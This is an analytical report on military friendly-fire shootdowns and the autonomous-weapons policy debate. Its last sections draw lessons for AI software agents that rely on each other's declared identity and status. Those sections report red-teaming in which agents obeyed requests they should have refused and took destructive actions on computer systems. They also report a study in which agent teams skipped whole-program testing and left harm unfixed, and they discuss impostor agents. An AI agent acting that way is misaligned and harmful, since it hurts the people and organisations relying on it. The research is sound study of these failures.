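The investigators placed most of the blame on the captain. They concluded that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also thought he could have understood and reduced the equipment and training problems beforehand.

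Their account of that night is more sympathetic to him. They found that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited his options. They also blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology.

Investigators found that watchstanders, the people on duty across the strike group, had enough information and time to prevent the attack. They had failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when a superior seems to be making a mistake. In Eyer's account, for example, someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently enough for the cruiser's crew to take notice.

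Readers of the Navy's own summary could easily underestimate how much the equipment contributed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only poor joint training, a lack of forceful backup and a lack of cohesion in the group. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, although its article lists malfunctions in the IFF and in the surveillance aircraft's radar. But the investigators' conclusion about the captain, as TWZ quotes it, includes the poor condition of the ship's IFF and Link 16. The investigators evidently thought that the faults mattered but that the crew should have coped with them.

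Outsiders cannot easily check this judgement because the Navy redacted many of the report's conclusions. Hindsight may also have influenced the judgement, as Hawley thought it had influenced the Army board that reviewed the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. Evidence that a jet was friendly looks much clearer after a mistake than it did at the time, among dozens of other reports.

Senior officers accepted some responsibility. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. He added that an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to ask more questions.

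The captain left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times describes him as relieved of his post, but The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the report does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause. A senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* said the Navy had taken action against everyone involved. The measures ranged from withdrawing a sailor's qualification to stand watch to proceedings under military law, but the Navy has not published the results.

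### Repairing the fleet's software

The IFF software problem extended beyond the *Gettysburg* and beyond cruisers. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the Red Sea fighting, and the Navy identified several faults in the Aegis software that put crews at risk.

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. It had also begun 15 training initiatives, set up an office to include the lessons of such accidents in future training, and planned to send the report to dozens of units. Officials praised the speed of the software work, but one said it was still under way.

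These measures address the known faults and some of the training problems. They may do less to stop another crew from assuming, as this one did that night, that its equipment is working, because new faults will appear. As a simple precaution, each shift could test the equipment against an aircraft it knows to be friendly and tell the next shift the result.

### What had changed since 2003?

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board criticised the performance of encrypted IFF, the poor exchange of information between air-defence systems, and operators' trust in largely automatic equipment. All three problems contributed in some form to the *Gettysburg* shootdown. In each of these shootdowns, the jet was also returning from a mission, so it was flying toward its own side's defences, as an attacker would.

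| | Patriot batteries, 2003 | USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the crew thought it was attacking** | An anti-radiation missile; a ballistic missile | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| **How the error began** | Software displayed a missile symbol | The jets appeared as unknown |
| **IFF** | The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power; no reported fault in the F/A-18's | The ship did not reliably display replies or match them to tracks |
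| **Other information** | Poor communications left a battery without the wider air picture | Link 16 was unreliable, and the crew did not know the flight plan |
| **Decision to fire** | The crew, for the Tornado; disputed for the F/A-18 | The captain |
| **Time available** | About a minute or less for the Tornado | Enough to prevent the attack, according to investigators |

The most important difference is that Patriot operators believed a symbol that wrongly indicated a missile, while the *Gettysburg*'s crew relied on their equipment to mark friendly aircraft and so misread the absence of a friendly label. After 2003, the Army taught operators to question a missile symbol, but that would not necessarily teach them to ask whether their IFF was working.

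The faulty equipment was also in a different place. After the Tornado was shot down, the RAF introduced a test of each aircraft's transponder after take-off and improved the cockpit warning. Neither step would have helped the F/A-18s if their transponders were working and the ship was losing the replies.

Mode 5 was supposed to correct the weaknesses of Mode 4. The failures on the *Gettysburg* concern how the ship handled Mode 5 replies, and do not show that the encryption or signal was poor. DOT&E had reported similar difficulties in 2013, when Aegis had trouble querying other craft and some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identities directly over Link 16. It is unclear whether the 2024 faults had the same cause.

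In both 2003 and 2024, people knew about some of the technical problems before the shootdowns but did not pass the information on. In 2003, Patriot units in different countries failed to share reports of false missile tracks. In 2024, some of the *Gettysburg*'s crew knew about its IFF failures, but the people on duty the night of the shootdown did not.

Software played a smaller part in the decision to fire in 2024 than in 2003. According to Hawley, Patriot launched at the F/A-18 in 2003 without anyone knowingly approving it. In 2024, the captain of the *Gettysburg* decided to attack, and investigators thought he had time to make a better decision. His approval didn't prevent the mistake because he and his team had the same false picture of what was in the air.

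In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea made a mistake like the *Gettysburg*'s and fired on an American MQ-9 drone. Its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the third day of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. US Central Command (CENTCOM) has confirmed only the basic facts. It announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets at 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March (11:03 p.m. on 1 March, US Eastern time), during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

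On 4 March, TWZ relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets with three missiles. Many people had at first assumed that a missile battery on the ground was responsible. The Journal cited three people familiar with initial reports, who said it happened as several Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. One of the drones struck a base and killed six Americans.

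TWZ could not confirm the report but thought it plausible. Video of one jet and the survival of all six crew members suggested that the jets were hit by smaller missiles, which fighters often carry. This is weak evidence because damage varies between engagements, and TWZ did not rule out a missile from the ground. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine had published a similar report based on its own sources. CENTCOM declined to comment to that magazine while the investigation continued.

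The press reports may not contradict CENTCOM's statement. A country's fighters are part of its air defences, so "Kuwaiti air defenses" could mean either an F/A-18 or a ground battery. CENTCOM has not said which it meant.

Neither version explains why anyone mistook the F-15Es for enemies. The Aviationist suggests wrong IFF codes or a malfunction as possible causes, but this is speculation. It also notes that a missing IFF reply would not normally justify firing, because Western air forces generally require a pilot to identify an aircraft by eye if other means fail. The pilot might have looked and made a mistake, as the F-15 pilots did over Iraq in 1994, or a controller might have given him false information. No public evidence favours one of these explanations over the others.

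If one pilot did fire all three missiles, a single false belief about the whole group of aircraft probably caused all three losses. An estimate of how often such mistakes happen should then count them as one incident.

Later publications have added little about the cause. On 24 September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers updated on 5 October, still listed the three jets as losses to friendly fire.

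Valduga points out that friendly fire accounted for three of the four F-15Es lost in the campaign. The fourth went down on a combat mission over Iran in April. Friendly fire's share of the losses is high partly because the enemy inflicted so few, as was also true of American deaths in the 1991 Gulf War.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected and was in good condition after the rescue, which several outlets attributed to an uncrewed boat. Two days later, CENTCOM said the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The assessment was preliminary, and a full investigation was under way.

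CENTCOM said Iran's Revolutionary Guard had launched several drone and missile attacks on merchant ships and American forces before the incident, a situation similar to those in the Red Sea and over Kuwait. The crew of the other aircraft may therefore have been looking for incoming weapons. CENTCOM did not say what the crew thought they were targeting.

Slayton describes it as unclear from the official wording whether a missile hit the F-16. Frank reports that officials had not identified the other aircraft or disclosed whether it had fired. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an unnamed US official confirmed to the Associated Press that the F-16 had crashed after American forces fired on it. It is still unclear whether the pilot ejected before or after any impact, whereas the first F/A-18 crew over the Red Sea ejected before the missile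 reached them.

Iranian officials had said before CENTCOM's announcement that another American aircraft had hit the jet. Their claim proved broadly consistent with the American assessment, but it does not explain the mistake. IFF may have been faulty, or the other crew might have misread a correct display, received the wrong target from a controller, or aimed at a real drone and endangered a friendly jet nearby. Each of these causes would need a different remedy, and repairing IFF would help with only some of them.

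## What do these cases imply for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves?

The shootdowns support neither a rule that a person must approve every shot nor one that leaves the decision to software. In most of the mistaken attacks a person consciously approved the shot, and in 2003 software had misidentified the aircraft for them. People saved aircraft when they had time to think and looked beyond the system's label. Designers can build some of that caution into an autonomous weapon, but each safeguard slows the weapon down, costs money or lets some attackers through.

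The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition, even though an operator can stop it. Such weapons have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

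### What each side argues

Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, calls for "new international law to ensure human control over force" on the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*. Human Rights Watch (2023) and a Harvard law clinic want a treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons, and American laws that do the same. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and limiting the targets, area and duration of use of all others. Supporters of these proposals argue that only a person can weigh the circumstances of an attack and answer for a mistake.

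Others argue that some attacks leave no time for a person to decide. Hawley has spent much of his career warning about Patriot's automatic mode, yet he accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together.

There is also an argument that machines could be more accurate than people, who made the fatal identifications in 1988 and 1994. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists precise operations that minimise harm to civilians among the benefits of military AI. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine can hold its fire when identification is uncertain, because it has no life of its own to protect.

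### Would a human decision have been enough?

Where the facts are known, a person chose to fire in every shootdown except perhaps that of Lieutenant White's F/A-18 in 2003. Requiring a human decision would therefore have changed little by itself. But people also avoided mistakes. The captain of the *Sides* judged Flight 655 harmless, and Patriot officers who examined the flight data spared White's wingman. They had more time than the crews that fired, or felt less threatened.

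A rule against automatic fire on crewed aircraft has another weakness, because the weapon must first identify the aircraft as crewed. In 2003 Patriot's software classified both jets as missiles. If Hawley's account of White's death is right, the system fired automatically at his jet after classifying it as a ballistic missile, and the rule would have allowed this. To protect aircrews, the rule would also have to require good evidence that a supposed missile is one.

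### Does the threat of saturation justify automatic fire?

Air defenses sometimes do need to fire without waiting for approval, but this was rare in the 2003 war, when Patriot had few ballistic missiles to engage. The Gulf states faced far heavier attacks in 2026, and a battery that waited for approval each time might have let some missiles through.

Patriot's history shows how designers can reuse logic for automatic fire in a setting where the original argument for it no longer holds. Hawley says an engineer told him that the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would be at risk there, and commanders in a nuclear war would accept almost any other risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where airliners and returning jets fly. Hawley calls its logic "brittle", meaning that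 it is unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations.

Saturation therefore justifies automatic fire against objects that behave like ballistic missiles during an attack, but it is a poor reason to leave automatic mode on all day or extend it to slower targets. Even during an attack, automatic fire is risky, because defenders may need it most when the sky is also full of friendly aircraft, as it was over Kuwait in March 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the shootdown there to autonomous weapons within days, though no published evidence shows that software caused it.

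### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

In 1988 the combat system on the *Vincennes* recorded a climbing aircraft with a civil code while the crew reported a descending F-14. Software that compared the crew's reports with the recorded data might have prevented the attack. In 1994 the AWACS received the Black Hawks' replies, but nobody told the fighter pilots. Software that passed friendly replies straight to the pilots might have prevented that attack too. Both cases support checking and sharing identities automatically, which does not require a machine to decide when to fire.

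A fully autonomous *Vincennes* might have done no better than Captain Rogers. It would have been under the same order to treat tracks from Iran as assumed enemies, and if it had applied his 20-mile limit literally, it would have fired sooner than he did.

The 2003 shootdowns count more directly against the claim because the software made the original mistake. Patriot still misclassified some targets in tests more than a decade later. Current AI is far more capable than Patriot's 2003 software and may recognise missiles and aircraft much better. But much of what went wrong came from missing information, which a better classifier would not have supplied. A battery had not loaded its Mode 1 codes, a ship's crew had not reported a fault, and a flight schedule had not reached the people who needed it.

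None of the investigations compares the error rates of people and machines under the same conditions. Such a comparison would have to include crews that use automated aids, since almost nobody now identifies distant aircraft without them. Arkin's point also applies less to air defence than to an expendable drone on patrol, because a Patriot battery can lose soldiers if it waits too long, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

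### If people supervise badly, should they supervise at all?

Hawley's claim that people are poor supervisors of fast automation weakens the case for relying on a human veto. The directive's category of "operator-supervised" weapons depends on an operator being able to stop a mistaken engagement before it does unacceptable damage. In the Tornado shootdown, three minutes passed between classification and impact, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Nobody intervened, because the crew believed the missile symbol.

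Hawley's claim is not an argument for removing people, however. In 2017 he placed automated weapons in a "dangerous middle ground", where the machine still needs human help at critical moments but the person is badly placed to give it. Either full manual control or reliable autonomy would avoid this, but a saturation attack can rule out manual control, and he did not think autonomy was reliable yet. He expected accidents to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

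He still thought careful use was possible with better training and earlier testing. Developers should see how people work with a prototype while they can still change the design. The Pentagon usually did most of this testing near the end of development, when it had little time or money for a redesign.

### What does the law require in case of doubt?

The principle of distinction in the law of armed conflict requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Additional Protocol I adds duties of precaution. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

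The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if it is unclear whether the person is one. If it is unclear whether an object that normally serves civilians, such as a house or school, is helping the enemy's military action, they must presume that it is not. An airliner is such an object, but a radar track may give little sign that the aircraft is an airliner.

States disagree about how much doubt is needed to trigger the presumption of civilian status. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applied only in cases of substantial doubt and did not override a commander's duty to protect troops. American military lawyers long resisted the presumption. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

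These duties protect friendly forces much less. A British Tornado is a military aircraft, and the principle of distinction does not protect it from its own side. A machine could follow the presumption of civilian status perfectly and still shoot down a friendly jet it had correctly identified as military. Protection from friendly fire comes mainly from rules of engagement, training and equipment, so designers need to build it in separately.

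### What should "unidentified" mean to a machine?

A person can hear "unidentified" as a reason to look again. Software does only what its designers have attached to the label, and they may have attached very different facts to the same word:

- nobody has queried the track
- the interrogator is faulty, or its condition is uncertain
- a working interrogator sent valid queries and received no reply
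- a reply arrived, but the system could not match it to a track.

Only the third of these four states is evidence about the aircraft. A machine should record them separately and treat each as a reason to hold fire and gather more information. It should fire only if it has positive evidence of a threat.

Commanders may still need to treat unknown tracks as targets in a particular zone during an attack. That is a judgement about which risk to accept, and the system should record it as a temporary order from a named person instead of changing the tracks' identity to "hostile". The drawback of this approach is that an attacker who stays silent and shows no other sign of hostility will get closer before the weapon fires.

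### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. According to Just Security, the phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who also co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments, as saying that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

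Its requirements vary with the amount of control an operator keeps.

| Type of weapon | What it can do | Does it need special approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, but an operator can stop it | Yes, with exceptions for certain defences against equipment |
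| Autonomous without such supervision | Selects and engages targets without further human action | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Senior officials must give special approval before formal development and again before the military fields the weapon. The main exception for supervised weapons is for defending occupied bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks. Patriot would probably not need this approval in either mode, because an operator selects the target in semi-automatic mode and the system defends people against missiles in automatic mode. However, the exception depends on correct identification, and the targets identified as missiles in 2003 were crewed aircraft.

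Weapons that are exempt from the special review still need rigorous testing. The Department of Defense requires realistic trials against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and further tests after software changes. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt an operator for more input. Its display must clearly show the state of the system and which actions the operator and the machine will each perform.

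These provisions address several failures in these cases. An operator in 2003 needed to know that making a launcher ready would fire a missile, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew needed to know that their IFF was faulty. But a written requirement does not guarantee a good display. In Hawley's experience, the older demand for "positive human control" had little effect on how the military developed or used its air defences.

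The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including excessive collateral damage. Its goal is to reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels", but it gives no number. It makes clear that this does not mean removing all risk by never firing. A single figure would be hard to set because an error rate that is tolerable in a saturation attack could be intolerable on a quiet day with thousands of friendly flights.

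The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the special approvals under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit the use of waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, would amend federal law to require notification of waivers.

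### Revisions in 2026

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Just Security treated the update as pending before the deadline, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI, but also for faster adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

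*Defining Autonomy*, a proposal for the update from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This would bring the source of the 2003 errors under review even when a person fires the weapon. It could also slow the approval of many useful programs that don't fire weapons.

Just Security calls for a clearer limit on what counts as a "specific target group". In its example, a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, they may find different ones, and the commander's original identification no longer applies.

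In Congress, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved the rules, but committee approval does not make them law.

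### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the review conference of November 2026 as a chance to settle what could form the basis of a future agreement.

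Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, but the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding agreement in 2026.

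In *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Stanciuc (2026) attributes the outcome to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States and argued that most countries supported work toward a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people could take a pessimistic view of it. For at least two more years, then, limits specific to autonomous weapons will come mainly from national policies such as the American directive, and the existing law of armed conflict will continue to apply.

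### Design choices and what they cost

A weapon should never treat a missing IFF reply as sufficient reason to attack. Designers must also keep the missing reply from influencing the decision through the classification software, as it did with Patriot in 2003, or at least stop the system from counting it twice. Under this rule, the weapon needs expensive sensors that can positively recognise a threat, and it may fail to stop a hostile aircraft that gives no other sign of being hostile. The rule matters even more against small drones, since many friendly ones carry no transponder.

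Before firing, the weapon could require agreement between sources that are unlikely to fail together, such as its own radar and a flight schedule. The Cove points out that the other aircraft in the Tornado's pair had working IFF, a clue that might have led the crew to doubt the missile symbol. But an enemy can exploit such a rule by following friendly aircraft home, and a battery that has lost its data links may be unable to check another source when it is under attack.

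The Cove, like the RAF board, recommends narrower classification criteria, but these could cause the system to miss a missile that intelligence officers did not know about.

The weapon's display should show when the interrogator last received a correct reply from a known friend, and whether the data links are working. The weapon could also leave automatic mode by itself when one of these checks fails. Such a warning would have helped the *Gettysburg*'s new shift. But frequent false warnings would teach crews to ignore them, and an enemy could force the weapon out of automatic mode just before an attack by jamming the identification equipment. Commanders would need a way to override the change, knowing the risk.

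Commanders can restrict automatic fire to a defined area for a few minutes at a time, after telling friendly aircraft to stay out. This limits the damage from an error and forces someone to reconsider the decision before renewing it. But friendly pilots lose the use of that airspace, and a damaged jet may have to cross it anyway. Attackers may also arrive outside the area or just after the permission expires.

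These weapons need a stop order that reaches every launcher, takes priority over other commands and, where possible, aborts missiles already in flight. Each command should also have only one meaning, unlike the 2003 order to make launchers ready. A person must also give the stop order promptly, which nobody did in the *Gettysburg* shootdown. Several people should therefore have authority to stop an engagement, even though one of them might wrongly stop a necessary defence.

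Designers must also decide what happens when a weapon loses contact with its commanders. If it stops firing, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link, but if it continues, nobody can correct a mistake. Designers may have good reason to let a weapon that protects a crowded base keep firing at ballistic missiles, but they have much less reason to let one that hunts for targets over a wide area continue.

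NSPM-11 requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from switching off a weapon during a war, but it also means a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault must persuade the military to act.

### One error in many copies

The United States deployed 63 Patriot batteries in 2003, according to The Cove, and broad classification criteria could cause more than one of them to misclassify aircraft. But their crews differed in training, position and available time, which is partly why one group of officers did not fire on White's wingman. Fully autonomous weapons with the same software and similar data would vary less.

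Suppose 50 identical drones each meet a friendly vehicle on every mission, and each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking it. If the errors are independent, about one mission in 20 will include a mistake, almost always a single one. If the same unusual condition misleads every drone at once, 999 missions in 1,000 will have no mistakes and the other will have 50. The average number of mistakes per mission is 0.05 in both cases. These figures are invented, but they show why drones with a good average record may still pose a risk of disaster that a few hundred trials might not reveal.

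Identical software has an advantage too, since engineers can correct every copy once they understand a fault. Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for use, the directive requires evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A hurried correction can introduce a new error into every copy, so the military could install it on a few weapons first and leave the rest in semi-automatic mode until testing is complete. It could also use a different program to check targets, but it would then have to pay for both and decide what the weapon should do when their results differ.

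## What carries over to software agents that rely on each other's declared status?

A software agent is an AI program that acts for a person or organisation, often by dealing with other programs. An agent that buys office supplies, for example, must decide whether another program really represents a supplier. The shootdowns' lessons about evidence carry over well to this decision. A valid credential shows that a program holds the right key, and an expired one is weak evidence of an impostor. The lessons about when to act carry over less well, because software can often wait for more information.

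### How agents introduce themselves

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a public protocol that lets agents from different companies send each other tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a short file at a standard web address. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed version of this card with five fields: the agent's name, a description of its work, the interfaces through which it accepts messages, its version and its skills. None of these fields shows whom the agent acts for or what that person has allowed it to do.

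The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate based on the capabilities they declare, without sharing their internal plans or tools. The receiving agent is therefore in much the same position as an IFF operator, who sees a reply but can't see inside the aircraft that sent it.

*A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), calls an unsigned card "a suggestion" and advises treating it as untrusted input. Cards have supported digital signatures since July 2025, and version 1.0 of the protocol specifies how to create and check them. But A2A has no standard registry, so agents have no official list in which to look up an unfamiliar agent.

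Honest agents can fail these checks too. AG2's *Card signing*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, warns that if a developer signs a card and the software then changes one of its settings, the signature no longer matches. Version 1.0 also changed the message format, and Ghumare notes that the toolkits for six programming languages do not all adopt a new version at the same time. Until they do, some agents may be unable to read each other's messages without a compatibility mode, much as Allied aircraft and ships had mismatched IFF sets in 1943.

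### What each kind of evidence proves

Suppose a program offers to sell paper on behalf of a known supplier. It could support the offer with four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open | Nearest military equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim:** "I sell for this supplier" | Somebody sent the message | Whether any of it is true | A Mode 3 reply |
| **Signed claim** | The holder of a particular key signed it, and nobody has altered it since | Who controls the key, and whether the claim is true | A valid Mode 4 reply |
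| **Delegated permission:** "This agent may sell up to £10,000 of paper until 30 June" | The supplier granted those powers, if the key is the supplier's | Whether the agent will use them as the supplier intended | An entry in the daily flight order |
| **Record of behaviour:** 300 earlier orders | What the agent did in those cases, if the record is accurate | What it will do this time | A track that radar has followed since take-off |

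Ghumare stresses that checking a card's signature is a separate step from deciding whether to trust the organisation behind the key. As with encrypted IFF, a valid signature does not show whether the key has been stolen.

A record of behaviour is useful only if it belongs to the agent now making the offer. An operator could replace the AI model behind an agent without changing its name, and 300 good orders would then be little evidence of how the next one will go. An agent could also escape a bad record by returning under a new name, unless the record is tied to the person or company that runs it.

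### Proposals for agent identity

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) starts from the fact that AI agents are not legal entities. It proposes "identity binding", which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, without necessarily revealing the name to the other party. It also proposes certification, to give assurance about an agent's behaviour and properties, and agent IDs, to hold such information about one running copy of an agent.

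Certification is probably the hardest of these to do well. A certifier can check a company's registration once, but an agent's behaviour depends on its model, tools and instructions, and any of these may change after the tests.

South and colleagues (2025) focus on permission in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They want third parties to be able to check that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted it the necessary permissions. They think this need not differ much from how people already let a calendar application read their appointments, though agents' greater autonomy calls for more care.

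Delegation is harder to check when an agent passes part of its task to a second agent, which may pass it to a third. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* includes such chains among the cases that identity systems need to handle. If every agent in a chain receives the full powers of the person who started it, one careless or dishonest agent can misuse all of those powers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began consulting on agent identity and authorization in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys. It proposes starting with agents inside organisations and addressing external agents from untrusted sources later. The initial scope therefore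 excludes a purchasing agent dealing with an unfamiliar supplier.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that standards bodies have mostly treated agents as "workloads" (running programs) rather than as users. It also describes a proposal for a registry that names an owner for every identity. Such a registry suits a company that runs all the agents itself, but when a buyer's agents deal with a supplier's, the two companies would have to recognise each other's registries.

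NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes common practice as much weaker than the proposals. People often share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Many agents carry long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them, and developers often leave such keys unprotected in files and logs. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to its user, with short-lived, narrow permissions.

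In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens, the digital passes that programs present to online services. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. In October, NIST followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

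*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk, reports that the consultation drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST was still planning its demonstration project. The US government has the same problem with its own agents. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), intelligence official Doug Cossa says the government has no unified system for establishing agents' identities across agencies.

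### When agents believe a false claim

An agent may accept a false claim of authority even when it could have checked. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Natalie Shapira and colleagues spent several weeks trying to make autonomous agents misbehave in a live laboratory. The agents complied with requests they should have refused and took destructive actions on the computer systems they used. These incidents show a real danger, but not how often an ordinary agent would make the same mistakes.

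A useful measurement would need to include both how often agents accept false claims and how often they reject true ones. An agent that refused everyone would never accept an impostor, but it would also be useless.

The test would also need a realistic mix of true and false claims, because an agent that does well in a test full of impostors might reject many honest partners in ordinary business.

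### Teams that check less

Agents also rely on each other's declared status within a single team. When one agent marks its part of a job as finished, the others may build on it without checking whether the whole works. Srinivasan and colleagues studied this kind of failure by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams of copies of the same AI model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The researchers made it impossible to meet both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Each team had a manager and eight coders. Each coder received one part of the program and could not message the other coders.

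Programs written by teams usually caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for two other recent models, but only 5 and 1 for the remaining two. But more capable models did not always do worse in teams. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17.

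The main explanation in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they noticed. Averaged over the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points. This explanation worked much less well for the news recommender.

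These results have some weaknesses. All the models came from Anthropic. Another AI model judged from the agents' transcripts whether they had noticed a harm, and it already knew how each run had ended. That may have introduced hindsight bias.

Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat gave mixed results. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole program who could change any part of it.

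The coders resemble the AWACS crew of 1994, who did not warn the fighter pilots about the helicopters, and the sailors of 2024 who did not insist that the jets were friendly. In each case, some members of the group had information that could have prevented harm, but nobody made sure it changed the decision.

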